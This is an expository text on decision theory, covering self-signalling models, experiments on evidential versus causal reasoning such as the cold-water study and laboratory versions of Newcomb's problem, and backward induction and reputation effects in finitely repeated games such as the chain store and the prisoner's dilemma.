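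Suppose a person is equally likely to be generous or selfish. A generous person gains 1 from giving money to a beggar, and a selfish person loses 5. Being certain of one's generosity is worth 8 more than being certain of one's selfishness. If people take a gift at face value, as proof of generosity, a selfish person who gives has a net gain of 3 and wrongly concludes that he is generous.

Someone who allows for this motive takes a gift as weaker evidence of generosity. If selfish people always gave, a gift would leave the probability that the giver is generous at one half, which is worth only 4, less than giving costs a selfish person. In equilibrium, selfish people give 60% of the time, so a gift raises the probability to 5/8, which is worth 5, exactly what giving costs them. Bodner and Prelec call an interpretation that allows for the motive "true", as opposed to "face-value".

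Whether self-signalling is evidential reasoning depends on what the person values. If he enjoys thinking well of himself, giving causes that enjoyment, and CDT counts it like any other pleasure. If he wants to *be* generous, whatever he believes about himself, giving can't make him so, because his type is already fixed. Only EDT would then count the evidence his gift provides as a reason to give. Someone who sees only the gift can't tell which of these motives led to it.

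### Personal rules

Many people follow rules they have made for themselves, such as smoking only after meals or keeping the rent money in a separate envelope. Bénabou and Tirole ask how such a rule can restrain anyone, since the person who made it can break it at any time. They answer that people have a reputation with their later selves.

In the model, a person faces the same temptation in two periods, like a smoker on two successive Saturdays. Each morning, he can start smoking straight away or try to abstain. If he tries, he decides in the afternoon, when the craving begins, whether to hold out or give in. Suppose that smoking from the morning is worth 30 to him, trying and then giving in is worth 40, and holding out is worth 70, which is 90 in later benefits minus 20 for discomfort.

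Temptation distorts these values at the moment of choice. In the morning, smoking straight away feels worth 50 instead of 30. In the afternoon, the discomfort of 20 feels like 40 if he is strong-willed and 56 if he is weak-willed. Holding out brings 50 more in later benefits than giving in, so a smoker who gives no thought to next week holds out if he is strong-willed and gives in if he is weak-willed.

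By the next Saturday, he remembers what he did but not how strong the craving felt. If $\rho$ is his probability of being strong-willed, and he expects a weak-willed person to give in this time, he tries to abstain when

$$70\rho + 40(1-\rho) > 50, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad \rho > \frac{1}{3}.$$

Suppose he starts at one half. If he is weak-willed and gives in on the first Saturday, remembering the lapse will convince him of his weakness, and the next week he won't even try. That would cost him 10, or 9 at a discount factor of 0.9. On the first Saturday, holding out feels worse than giving in by 56 − 50 = 6. If he would remember the lapse with probability $\lambda$, he holds out when

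$$9\lambda \geq 6, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad \lambda \geq \frac{2}{3}.$$

Self-signalling works only if the smoker forgets how he felt but remembers what he did. If he could recall exactly how strong the craving was, he would learn nothing more about his willpower from his behaviour. If he were likely to forget a lapse, he would have little reason to avoid one. Bénabou and Tirole support the first assumption with research by Daniel Kahneman and others, which found that people's later evaluations of painful medical procedures differ systematically from what they reported at the time. People also have a motive to misremember their feelings, which are harder to check than their actions.

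CDT can explain everything this smoker does. During the craving he knows how strong his will is, so he learns nothing about it by holding out. He holds out because his later self will have forgotten this and will infer it from what he did. EDT agrees with CDT here. The smoker is in much the same position as the ordinary agent who one-boxed to influence a predictor, except that the observer is himself a week later.

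A less confident smoker can't simply imitate a strong-willed one. Suppose he starts at one quarter and would remember a lapse nine times in ten. If weak-willed people always held out, holding out would leave his confidence at one quarter, too low for him to try again. In equilibrium they hold out about 63% of the time, so a Saturday with no remembered lapse raises his confidence to one third, just enough for him to try again. Bénabou and Tirole infer that strict parents can do harm. If someone else had forced the smoker to abstain on the first Saturday, he would have learned nothing about his willpower and wouldn't try on the second.

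Personal rules can also become too strict. If a person can't be sure afterwards whether an exception was justified, even a reasonable one may look to him like weakness. He may then keep working or dieting when he would be better off stopping. Bénabou and Tirole explain some compulsive behaviour this way, including workaholism and anorexia. They find that it is more likely when self-confidence is low and excuses are hard to verify. Like the doctor who prescribed aspirin to prove that he wasn't a bad type, these people do something only because of what it will later indicate about them.

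### Is a lapse a cause or only a symptom?

Bénabou and Tirole built on work by the psychiatrist George Ainslie, who argued that people resist temptation by treating each choice as a precedent. A dieter who expects to repeat today's choice on every similar day has more at stake than one slice of cake. Bénabou and Tirole find Ainslie "much more elusive" about why one lapse should lead to another, though they think his remarks suggest that people are learning how strong their wills are.

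Another possibility is that later selves respond to a lapse as a grim-trigger partner would, by giving up on cooperation. Ainslie describes personal rules as promises to cooperate with one's later states of motivation. Bénabou and Tirole chose not to model personal rules this way, partly because such a game has infinitely many equilibria. In such a game, a person who had lapsed could also agree with himself to start afresh. This is harder in their own model, because the lapse has changed what he believes about himself.

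A lapse might also indicate later lapses without causing them. If a weak will leads someone to eat cake today and again next week, eating it today is evidence that he will eat it next week, even if he will have forgotten today's slice by then. EDT counts this against eating the cake, but CDT doesn't. Ainslie's observation that a person's current choice can swing his expectations about later ones fits both explanations, because the changed expectation may discourage him from trying or may just be an accurate forecast.

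The psychologists Kris Kirby and Barbarose Guastello tested in 2001 whether people link their choices in this way. Bénabou and Tirole report that the experimenters first found two sums for each participant that produced a preference reversal. The participant preferred the smaller sum today to the larger one in six days, but preferred the larger sum in 16 days to the smaller one in ten. The experimenters then offered the immediate choice again and explained that the same choice would return in 10, 20, 30 and 40 days, and that participants were completely free to choose differently each time. A third of participants switched to waiting for the larger sum.

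Suppose that taking the smaller sum now feels worth 5 more than waiting, but that waiting on each of the four later occasions is worth 2 more than not waiting, as valued today. Someone who is sure he will choose the same way every time compares a loss of 5 with a gain of 8, so EDT recommends waiting. CDT recommends it only if waiting today would *cause* his probability of waiting to rise by more than 5/8 on each later occasion.

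When the experimenters added that the present choice was the best indication of the later ones, 46% switched, though the difference from 33% was not statistically significant. When participants had to choose once for the whole series, 84% chose to wait. Most people therefore wanted to be patient throughout, and some apparently saw today's choice as connected with the later ones. The experiment can't show whether they thought the connection was causal.

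### Cold water and votes

A clearer test needs an outcome that the participants' choices can't affect. Quattrone and Tversky (1984), in *Causal versus diagnostic contingencies*, had 38 undergraduates hold a forearm in cold water, exercise, and then put the arm back in the water. Before the second immersion, the experimenters told some students that people with a long life expectancy tolerate cold water better after exercise, and told the others that such people tolerate it worse. On the second trial, the students' tolerance changed in the direction they had been told went with a long life expectancy.

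According to a Stanford University News Service report on a later colloquium where Tversky spoke, the students thought the study was about how rapid temperature changes affect heart rate. The supposed difference in life expectancy came from having one of two types of heart. Most students denied consciously trying to change their result, and the few who admitted it were less confident in what the test indicated about their health.

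The students could not change their hearts by keeping an arm in the water, and there was no later round in which doing so could benefit them. This makes the experiment much closer to Newcomb's problem than the smoker's case is, but it doesn't prove that the students reasoned as EDT recommends. A student may have wanted the relief of believing that his heart was healthy, and that relief would have been an effect of his behaviour.

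The denials also suggest that the students were not openly reasoning evidentially. A student who knows that he is holding on only to get a good result has little reason to trust that result. Some defenders of EDT develop this point into what they call the tickle defence. Tversky thought that people had to deny the attempt to themselves to conclude that they were healthy. In Bodner and Prelec's terms, the students were taking their own acts at face value.

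Sloman, Fernbach and Hagmayer (2010), in *Self-deception requires vagueness*, explain such behaviour by distinguishing between intervening and observing, as the operator $do$ does in a causal model. A person who intervenes on his own behaviour may prefer to think that he is merely observing it, because an observation can support a flattering diagnosis. They proposed that people can do this only when the situation is vague enough to allow either view, and tested the idea in four experiments with a dot-tracking task. If they are right, people who seem to follow EDT in such cases may actually be confused about whether they chose their behaviour. Mijović-Prelec and Prelec (2010), in *Self-deception as self-signalling*, also link self-deception to self-signalling, with a formal model and an experiment.

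Quattrone and Tversky compared behaviour of this kind with the doctrine of predestination. Calvinists believed that God had already chosen who would be saved, so good works could only be a sign of salvation. Catholics believed that good works helped them to earn it. A Calvinist could therefore have the stronger motive to behave well, since a single sin was enough to show that he was not among the chosen, while a Catholic could make up for it or confess. In the same way, taking both boxes once was enough to end an agent's reputation for being the commitment type. But a Calvinist's conduct could never influence God's decision, so even a lifetime of repeated choices gave him no causal reason to be good for the sake of his salvation.

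Quattrone and Tversky's other experiment was about voting, where the supposed influence is on other people. Wikisum's *Quattrone and Tversky*, a set of anonymous student notes, describes the design. The 315 undergraduates who took part imagined supporting one of two parties in a country with four million supporters of each party and four million independents. Some read that the two parties' supporters would turn out at equal rates, so the independents would decide the election. Others read that the independents would divide evenly, so the result would depend on which party got more of its supporters to vote.

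More students said they would vote when they read that the supporters' turnout would decide the election, although a single vote had the same causal effect whichever theory of the election they read. Suppose a party has four million supporters, and one supporter's decision to vote raises her estimate of their turnout by a tenth of a percentage point. She would then expect 4,000 more votes for her party, although her decision adds only one. EDT can therefore recommend voting when the benefit of one extra vote is too small for CDT to recommend it.

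According to the notes, students who read this theory were also more likely to think that their decision would affect other supporters. If they thought the effect was causal, they could have been following CDT with a false belief about what their votes do. Another objection in the notes is that the survey was hypothetical, and people may not do in a real election what they say they would do. That objection doesn't apply to the cold-water experiment, in which students had to bear real discomfort.

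Later research on self-image covers many more situations than these two. Bénabou and Henkel survey laboratory, online and field experiments on behaviour such as avoiding information, making excuses and telling the truth, and discuss threats to the validity of the usual methods. One difficulty is that people learn to care what others think of them long before they enter a laboratory. Wolff, in *Self-Image, Self-Signaling, and the Socially Adapted Mind*, argues that what looks like self-signalling in experiments comes from habits that suit everyday life, where other people are watching and reputation matters. On this view, a student keeps his arm in the water because appearing healthy or tough usually has good effects, even if it has none in the experiment.

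### Newcomb's problem in the laboratory

Experimenters have also given people Newcomb's problem itself. In *Thinking through uncertainty*, Shafir and Tversky (1992) wanted a version that did not suggest that a choice could affect an earlier prediction. According to *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers*, which reviews this research, their predictor was a fictitious computer program that based its predictions on an existing database. Of 40 participants, 26 took one box and 14 took both.

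This majority for one-boxing was smaller than in earlier studies. In 1979, Kenneth MacCrimmon and Stig Larsson found that 17 of 19 participants would one-box, but some participants may have thought their choice could influence the past. The table also includes a count of letters from Gardner's readers that is larger than Nozick's.

| Source of the answers | Number of people | Chose one box |
|---|---|---|
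| Gardner's readers | 652 | 74% |
| MacCrimmon and Larsson | 19 | 89% |
| Shafir and Tversky | 40 | 65% |
| *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers*, first experiment | 99 | 85% |
| *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers*, second experiment | 92 | 34% |

Shafir and Tversky thought there was no good reason to one-box if backwards causation was excluded. They attributed one-boxing to quasi-magical thinking, in which people act as if they could influence the outcome without believing that they can. Someone who accepts EDT would reply that this assumes CDT is right.

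Shafir and Tversky found a similar pattern in the prisoner's dilemma. Many participants defected when they knew the other player's choice, whichever it was, but cooperated when they didn't know it. Shafir and Tversky took this as a failure to think through each case separately, since someone who would defect in either case should defect without knowing which it is. But EDT recommends this pattern to a player who expects the other to choose as she does, because her choice is evidence of the other's only until she learns what the other chose. A wish to be known as a cooperator explains the pattern less well, because it would give her a reason to cooperate whether or not she knew the other's choice.

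The two newer experiments raise doubts about how many one-boxers reason as EDT recommends. Participants imagined a game show on which they could take or refuse a thousand dollars, after a machine with a perfect record had predicted their choice. The second experiment added a statement that the machine collected its information before the show. It also checked participants' understanding with four questions, including some about what they would receive if the machine was wrong. The first experiment had asked only about correct predictions. One-boxing fell from 85% in the first experiment to 34% in the second.

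*The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* attributes most of the fall in one-boxing to the extra questions, because Shafir and Tversky had also ruled out backwards causation and still found a majority of one-boxers. It proposes that people tend to treat a very strong correlation as causal until something draws their attention to the cases where it fails. On this account, many one-boxers follow something like CDT but make a tacit mistake about causation. But the two experiments also recruited people from different websites, so the fall may have had more than one cause. Each experiment excluded about 71% of its participants for failing checks or misunderstanding the instructions, and those who remained may not be typical.

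The two-boxers in these experiments do not clearly follow CDT either. The experimenters asked everyone to imagine waking with no memory of their decision, and to say which choice they would prefer to learn they had made. A causal theorist who took the thousand dollars should hope to learn that he had refused it, since that would mean he was almost certainly a millionaire. In the second experiment, 56 of the 61 two-boxers preferred to learn that they had taken the thousand. They may have wanted to find that they had stuck to their own view of the problem, or never have believed that the machine could predict them.

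## Games with a known last round

In a round that everyone knows is the last, there is no later round to influence, so CDT recommends taking both boxes, or defecting. Players who foresee this may then lose their reason to act differently in the round before, and so on back to the first. Solving a game from the last round to the first is called backward induction.

### Working back from the end

Suppose Lewis's two prisoners know that they will play exactly ten rounds. In the tenth, neither can influence anything the other does later, so each takes the thousand dollars. In the ninth, each is sure that the other will take the money in the tenth whatever happens now. Declining would therefore cost a thousand dollars and gain nothing, so both take it in the ninth round too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Each player ends up with $10,000, when both could have had $10 million.

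The folk theorem allows a huge variety of equilibria when the game has no known end. But *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* points out that when the game is repeated a finite number of times, even a thousand, every Nash equilibrium leads to defection in every round.

The philosopher Roy Sorensen wrote about iterated versions of both Newcomb's problem and the prisoner's dilemma in 1985. In *Infinite "Backward" Induction Arguments* (1999), he notes that the label "backward induction" covers a large family of paradoxical arguments. For Newcomb's problem, whether a backward induction argument works depends on how the predictor uses the fact that the game is about to end.

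### A predictor that reasons and one that copies

Against the copying predictor, a patient agent who started with an empty box earned $9,001,000 over ten rounds by one-boxing in the first nine and two-boxing in the last. Anyone who understands the payoffs could have predicted that last choice, but the predictor used only the agent's previous choice.

Suppose the predictor knows that the agent is a causal reasoner who wants money. It expects the agent to take both boxes in the tenth round, so it leaves that round's opaque box empty, whatever the agent chose before. The agent's ninth choice then has no effect on the tenth box, so the agent takes both boxes in the ninth round too. The predictor foresees this as well, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. All ten opaque boxes are therefore empty, and the agent leaves with $10,000.

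In the notation for causal diagrams, the copying predictor's last forecast is $F_{10} := C_9$, the agent's choice in round 9, while the reasoning predictor's last forecast is a constant. The agent can't change a constant, so the reasoning predictor's diagram has no arrows from earlier choices to later forecasts. Without those arrows, a causal reasoner has no reason to one-box.

A predictor might also reason only part of the way. Suppose it expects two-boxing in the last $d$ rounds and copies the previous choice before then. The agent's best total is

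$$(9-d)M + (d+1)K.$$

Each further round of foresight costs the agent $999,000. The copying predictor is right in only eight of the ten rounds, because it mispredicts the agent's first and last choices. The reasoning predictor is right in every round, but the agent would be much better off with the copying predictor.

### The chain store

In 1978, the economist Reinhard Selten used a different game to show how hard it can be to accept backward induction. A chain store has branches in 20 towns and faces one potential competitor in each. The competitors decide in turn whether to enter the market, and each can see what happened in earlier towns. If one enters, the chain can share the market or start a price war.

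| | Competitor's payoff | Chain's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Competitor stays out | 1 | 5 |
| Competitor enters, chain shares the market | 2 | 2 |
| Competitor enters, chain fights | 0 | 0 |

In the twentieth town, the chain has no later competitors to deter, so it will share the market, and the competitor enters. Fighting in the nineteenth town therefore can't keep the twentieth competitor out, so the chain will share there too, and the nineteenth competitor also enters. By induction, all 20 enter, the chain never fights, and it earns 40.

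Most people in the chain's position would probably rather fight early on. If fighting, or the threat of it, kept the first 17 competitors out and the chain didn't fight the last three, it would earn 17 × 5 + 3 × 2 = 91. Even if ten of those 17 entered and the chain started a price war with each, it would earn 41. Selten thought deterrence was irrational by the standards of game theory but reasonable given how people actually make decisions.

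Unlike the repeated dilemma, the chain store game has other Nash equilibria. If the chain would fight every competitor, they all do best to stay out, and the chain never has to carry out its threat. Backward induction excludes this equilibrium because the chain would not want to fight a competitor that entered in the last town.

### What an unexpected move would show

The induction relies on what the players would believe after an unexpected move, as well as on what they actually believe. A player who considers declining the thousand in the first round has to predict what her partner would do afterwards. The argument assumes that he would still expect her to take it in every later round. But he would have just seen her do something that, by the same argument, no rational player does. He might conclude that she was irrational, had made a mistake, or was trying to start a run of cooperation.

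Critics have used this point to claim that the argument fails. In *Backward-Induction Arguments*, Sobel thinks they escape the paradox by reading the assumptions as statements about what the players *are* like and know. He restores it by making the assumptions subjunctive, so that they also cover what players *would* be like and believe if someone had cooperated. Under this stronger assumption, nobody learns anything from a surprise, and players defect in every round.

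That seems to be the right way to state the argument, but it also shows how little the argument applies to real people. A player who had watched a chain store fight five price wars would need extraordinary confidence in the chain's rationality to expect it to give way in the sixth. Sobel stresses that the argument has limited implications for ordinary, imperfect players.

### An evidential reply in the last round

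Defenders of EDT can reject the argument at its first step. In the tenth round of the dilemma, the players choose at the same time. If they reason alike, each player's choice is evidence of the other's, as in the one-shot dilemma that Lewis discussed.

Suppose a player thinks there is a 40% chance that her partner will decline the thousand if she does, and a 30% chance if she takes it. Under EDT, declining is worth $400,000 and taking it is worth $301,000, so she should decline, although she thinks her partner will probably take it either way. In general, EDT recommends declining when

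$$P(\text{other declines} \mid \text{I decline}) - P(\text{other declines} \mid \text{I take}) > \frac{K}{M} = 0.001.$$

If both players reason this way, they may cooperate in the last round, and then no chain of defections runs back from it.

Taking the thousand in the ninth round may even lose the two players their cooperation in the tenth. If one took it while the other declined, they would learn that they were less alike than they had thought, and their choices would no longer be good evidence about each other. Both would then take the thousand in the tenth round. So an evidential reasoner can have a causal reason to cooperate in the ninth round, besides any evidence her choice gives about her partner's.

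The reply works only if the last choice provides some evidence that the players don't already have. If nine rounds of play, together with what each player knows about the other's reasoning, already settle what the other will do, then a player's own choice is no further evidence about it, and EDT recommends taking the thousand, as CDT does. An evidential reasoner who is certain that her partner follows CDT is in this position, since she knows he will take the thousand in the tenth round whatever she does.

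This limits what the reply can achieve against backward induction. The usual argument assumes that the players are rational, that they know this about each other, and that rational players defect in the last round. An evidential reasoner who accepts all three assumptions has no reason to cooperate. To defend cooperation she has to deny the third, which is what causal and evidential theorists disagree about in a single play, and denying it doesn't show a mistake in the steps that follow.

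Suppose the predictor works purely by reasoning and knows that the agent follows EDT, and the agent can retrace that reasoning before the last round. Once the agent has worked out the forecast, it knows whether the opaque box is full, and it takes both boxes either way. Only a forecast of two-boxing can therefore be correct. An EDT agent will one-box in the last round only if the predictor has information that the agent lacks, such as a scan of the agent's brain, or if the agent can't complete the predictor's reasoning before it has to choose.

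Some philosophers object to treating one's own choice as evidence at all. Gaifman's *Self reference and the acyclicity of rational choice* (1999) proposes a principle that rules out cycles in reasoning about choices, much as principles adopted by Bertrand Russell and others were meant to avoid logical paradoxes. The principle supports restrictions that Isaac Levi and Wolfgang Spohn had proposed on predicting one's own choices, and Gaifman also applies reasoning about cycles to the dilemma and Newcomb's problem. If an agent that is still deliberating can't assign probabilities to its own options, it is not obvious how taking one of them could give the agent evidence. A defender of EDT can answer that the formula requires only the probability of each state *given* an act, not a probability for the act itself.

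Cooperation can also be defended without relying on EDT. Spohn's *Dependency Equilibria* defends one-boxing and cooperation by including the agent's own present and future decisions in the agent's causal picture of the situation. If Hurley is right that cooperating appeals to players because of what they can bring about together, it should appeal to them as strongly in the tenth round as in the first. But a causal theorist will reply that neither player controls what the pair does, since each makes only one of the two choices and that choice can't affect the other.

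### An upper bound instead of a last round

Grim trigger worked in a game that continued with some probability after every round. In real life, though, two people who don't know how many times they will meet can still be sure it won't be more than a million. The philosopher Gregory Kavka argued in the 1980s that this is enough for backward induction. If the players ever reached the millionth round, they would know it was the last and defect. So they would also defect in the round before, if they reached it, and so on back to the first. John Carroll developed a similar argument.

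The assumption is harder to defend once we state it exactly. The players must agree on a particular maximum number of rounds, and each must be sure that the other accepts it and would still accept it on getting there. Suppose the maximum is a million. Someone who has just played round 999,999 will probably expect to be alive and playing tomorrow, so she would have more reason to think the maximum was wrong than that the next round must be the last. Backward induction starts with what players would do in that last round, but if the maximum is high enough that nobody could doubt it, nobody can imagine getting there.

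A weaker assumption may be enough. Suppose both players know that, from some round onwards, the chance of a further round is always at most $c$. A player who declines the thousand loses K now. The most she could gain in return is M in each later round, which is worth at most $cM/(1-c)$ in expectation. She therefore has no causal reason to decline if

$$\frac{cM}{1-c} < K, \quad \text{that is, if} \quad c < \frac{K}{M+K}.$$

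Once both players know that the chance of another round has fallen permanently below this level, they take the thousand in every remaining round and, by backward induction, in every earlier round too. With Lewis's sums, the level is one in 1,001, so the relationship would have to be almost certain to end immediately. If M were only twice K, a chance below one third would be enough. Kavka's conclusion is therefore much more plausible when the gains from cooperation are modest than when they are enormous.

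The number of rounds must also be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* shows that even a very small departure from common knowledge makes cooperation possible. A finitely repeated game can then have equilibria close to any outcome that is feasible and individually rational, as the folk theorem allows for games without a known end.

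### A small doubt about the chain store

Backward induction can also fail when players are unsure of another player's type. Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, return to the chain store and suppose that competitors think there is a small chance that the chain enjoys fighting. The chain knows whether it does. If it shares the market even once, competitors learn that it is an ordinary chain, and all the remaining ones enter.

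The result depends on $b$, which is Kreps and Wilson's symbol for the probability of a fight at which a competitor is indifferent between entering and staying out. With $n$ competitors left, the next one stays out if the probability that the chain enjoys fighting is above $b^n$. Since $b$ is less than 1, this threshold shrinks quickly as $n$ grows. In Selten's version, a competitor that enters gains 1 if the chain shares the market and loses 1 if the chain fights, so $b$ is one half.

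If competitors initially give the tough type a probability of one in ten, the threshold is 0.0625 with four competitors left and 0.125 with three. The first 17 therefore stay out, and the last three might enter. By Kreps and Wilson's formula, an ordinary chain expects to earn 91, the same amount Selten's informal deterrence plan would earn if it worked. Even with an initial probability of one in a thousand, competitors stay out until ten or fewer remain.

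The chain's threat is now credible because an ordinary chain would carry it out. Fighting costs it some profit in one town, but giving way would cost it much more in later towns.

### The boxes with a known end

The same method applies to the predictor that wants only to be right and assigns probability $\mu$ to the agent being the commitment type. Suppose everyone now knows the number of rounds, and nobody discounts later payoffs. The predictor fills the box if it thinks one-boxing is more likely than two-boxing, and may fill it or leave it empty if it thinks they are equally likely.

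Once an agent has taken both boxes, backward induction applies as before, and the agent gets K in each remaining round.

In the last round, an ordinary agent takes both boxes. The probability of one-boxing is then $\mu$, so the box is full if $\mu > 1/2$.

With two rounds left, one-boxing costs K and is worthwhile only if it makes the last box sufficiently more likely to be full. If $\mu$ is above one half, the agent one-boxes, because this keeps its reputation high enough for the predictor to fill the last box. If $\mu$ is below one half, an ordinary agent can't always one-box. The predictor would then learn nothing from the choice and leave the last box empty, so the agent would have given up K for nothing. Nor can an ordinary agent always take both boxes, because one-boxing would then prove that it was the commitment type and lead the predictor to fill the last box, which would give it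 a reason to one-box.

In equilibrium, the agent therefore one-boxes with some probability between 0 and 1. That requires it to be indifferent, which is possible only if one-boxing raises its reputation to exactly one half. By Bayes' rule, the new reputation is $\mu/p$, where $p$ is the overall probability of one-boxing, so

$$\frac{\mu}{p} = \frac{1}{2}, \quad \text{which gives} \quad p = 2\mu.$$

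The box with two rounds left is full if $2\mu > 1/2$, or $\mu > 1/4$. Repeating the argument for a third round gives $p = 4\mu$ and a threshold of one eighth. With $k$ rounds left, the box is full if

$$\mu > \left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^k.$$

An ordinary agent is certain to one-box as long as its reputation is above $(1/2)^{k-1}$, the threshold for the next round. Below that, it one-boxes with the probability $x$ that makes $p$ equal to $2^{k-1}\mu$:

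$$x = \frac{(2^{k-1}-1)\,\mu}{1-\mu}.$$

The predictor must also randomise. When the agent's choice leaves the predictor with even odds on the next one, it must fill the next box with probability K/M, or 0.001, which is just enough to compensate the agent for the K it gave up.

The table shows what happens with a prior of 0.01, provided the agent has not yet taken both boxes.

| Rounds left | Reputation | Chance that an ordinary agent one-boxes | Predictor's probability of one-boxing | Chance of a full box |
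|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 or more | 0.010 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 7 | 0.010 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 1 |
| 6 | 0.016 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.001 |
| 5 | 0.031 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.001 |
| 4 | 0.063 | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.001 |
| 3 | 0.125 | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.001 |
| 2 | 0.250 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.001 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.001 |

The box is certain to be full until the last six rounds. In a game of 100 rounds, an ordinary agent expects to earn $94,007,000 if the predictor starts with a one percent doubt that the agent is ordinary. If the predictor were certain from the start, the agent would earn $100,000.

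When the last round is known, the six uncertain rounds come at the end, because the predictor knows that an ordinary agent with many rounds ahead will protect its reputation. Halving the prior adds only about one round to this uncertain period. In the game with no known end, a stubborn predictor could leave the first six boxes empty.

Only about one ordinary agent in 99 reaches the last round without having taken both boxes, so an unbroken record of one-boxing raises the agent's reputation from 0.01 to one half. The mixing probabilities are better read as the predictor's uncertainty about when an ordinary agent will stop one-boxing, because an agent that mixes is indifferent between its options and CDT doesn't require it to use these exact probabilities.

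The example makes the predictor a player with something at stake. *A Robust Resolution of Newcomb's Paradox* also does this, but for a single play and with an agent who may be unsure who moves first. Its answer depends on how confident the agent is in the predictor. In the example above, the agent is sure that the predictor moves first, and it one-boxes only because there are more rounds to come.

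As long as the agent knows its own type and the predictor relies only on the record, EDT and CDT recommend the same choice, even in the last round.

### Why the dilemma needs a different type

A small chance that a prisoner always declines the thousand would not help in the dilemma, because a partner would take advantage of it. In *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982) instead suppose that one player, Column, assigns a small probability $\varepsilon$ to the other, Row, being able to play only tit for tat.

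If an ordinary Row ever departs from tit for tat, Column learns that he is ordinary, and both defect until the end. Column can cooperate until Row defects. This risks only one bad round if Row is ordinary but gains a great deal if Row plays tit for tat and many rounds remain. Row knows that Column can do at least this well, and he can do almost as well as Column by imitating tit for tat. So if enough rounds remain, an ordinary Row is certain to imitate tit for tat, and Column has good reason to cooperate.

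To say how many rounds are enough, Kreps and colleagues set the payoff for mutual defection at 0 and for mutual cooperation at 1. Let $a$ be the payoff to a lone defector and $b$, now a negative number, the payoff to a lone cooperator. Leaving aside equilibria that another equilibrium improves on for one player without harming the other, nobody defects while more than

$$1 + \frac{2a - 4b + 2\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$$

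rounds remain. The number doesn't depend on the length of the game. With Lewis's sums and a one percent chance of tit for tat, it is about 204, so in a game of a thousand rounds the players cooperate in nearly the first 800.

This bound is very loose. If Column were certain that Row played tit for tat, defection should occur only in the last round, but with $a = 1.5$ and $b = -1$ the formula still allows it in the last ten rounds. With Lewis's sums, the true period of defection could be much shorter than 200 rounds.

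The type of doubt matters more than its size. If Column is unsure only about Row's payoffs in a single round, and everyone knows that Column would rather defect, the only equilibrium is for both to defect in every round. If both players might prefer to answer cooperation with cooperation, they can cooperate until near the end, but only if each expects the other to. Mutual defection is also an equilibrium.

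An evidential reasoner could play much the same role as the tit-for-tat type. Suppose a causal reasoner thinks his partner may decline the thousand in the last round, but only if their choices have matched until then. If he took it in the ninth round, he would lose the chance of a million in the tenth, so he waits until the tenth to take it. His gain depends on her still believing that they think alike.

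#### How much the players must know

Cooperation until near the end can be rational even if nobody really doubts that Row is ordinary, as long as this is not common knowledge. Kreps and colleagues describe a case in which Row is almost certainly ordinary and Column knows that he is, but Row isn't sure that Column knows. Row then imitates tit for tat in the hope of deceiving Column, and Column pretends to be deceived because he too does better if they cooperate. The same can happen at higher levels, where Row knows that Column knows but Column isn't sure that Row knows this.

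Backward induction therefore needs an assumption that almost no real pair of players satisfies. But the reputation models have a similar weakness, because their results depend on which unlikely types they include. A small chance that a prisoner plays tit for tat leads to cooperation, while a small chance that he always defects doesn't. Kreps and Wilson suspect that a clever enough choice of types could produce almost any behaviour, and they say that nothing in game theory helps with that choice.

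Committed one-boxers are a plausible type of agent, at least in Newcomb's problem. If they made up more than half of all agents, the predictor would fill the opaque box even in the last round, and a causal reasoner would take both boxes and get M + K.

Reputation effects can also differ when both sides benefit from seeming stubborn. Kreps and Wilson consider a chain and a single competitor who meet repeatedly, each of whom might be a type that never gives way. An ordinary chain and an ordinary competitor may then keep fighting at a loss, each hoping that the other will stop first. Competitors who each play the chain only once have little reason to bluff. Newcomb's predictor resembles these one-time competitors because it gains nothing from seeming more stubborn than it is.

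### How people play when they know the end

Colin Camerer and Keith Weigelt published an early laboratory test of a reputation model in 1988, using a lending game in which borrowers could repay or default. James Andreoni and John Miller tested the model of the repeated dilemma in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (1993). They varied whether subjects could build reputations and how likely subjects thought their opponent was to be irrational or altruistic. The subjects' responses strongly supported the model's predictions.

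Other studies got conflicting results on how experience affects cooperation. In 1986, Reinhard Selten and Rolf Stoecker found that players began to defect earlier as they gained experience, as one would expect if they were learning backward induction. Andreoni and Miller found instead that the first defection came later with experience.

Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017), in *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, reanalysed data from five earlier experiments with 340 subjects and ran a new one at New York University. Subjects in the new experiment played 20 or 30 repeated games, each with a new partner, and knew how many rounds each game had. Some played games of four rounds and others games of eight. Some played an "easy" version and others a "difficult" one. The payoffs for mutual cooperation and mutual defection were the same in both versions, but in the difficult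 one a lone defector gained more and a lone cooperator lost more.

To measure how risky it is to start by cooperating, Embrey and colleagues compare grim trigger with permanent defection. With the payoff scale of Kreps and colleagues, let $g$ be what a lone defector gets above 1, $\ell$ what a lone cooperator loses, and $H$ the number of rounds. Grim trigger does better if the probability that the partner plays it too is more than

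$$\frac{\ell}{(H-1) + \ell - g}.$$

The comparison leaves out the best reply to grim trigger, which is to cooperate until the last round and then defect. The table gives the confidence the formula requires in each version of the experiment.

| Version | Rounds | Confidence needed | Cooperation in the first round, as subjects gained experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult | 4 | 85% | Fell |
| Difficult | 8 | 39% | Mostly stayed between 40% and 60% |
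| Easy | 4 | 41% | Mostly stayed between 40% and 60% |
| Easy | 8 | 19% | Rose to nearly 90% |

The two middle rows test the common explanation that people cooperate in long games because they find it hard to reason back through many rounds. The eight-round game requires twice as many steps of backward induction as the four-round game, but the confidence needed and the rate of first-round cooperation were almost the same in both. A longer game seems to encourage early cooperation mainly because it makes successful cooperation more valuable.

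Embrey and colleagues also explain why earlier studies seemed to conflict. With experience, subjects learned to use threshold strategies, which means cooperating until a certain round as long as the partner does, then defecting for the rest of the game. Before learning this, many switched back and forth between cooperating and defecting. As they became more consistent, they defected less in the early rounds, so their first defection came later on average, while their last cooperative choice came earlier.

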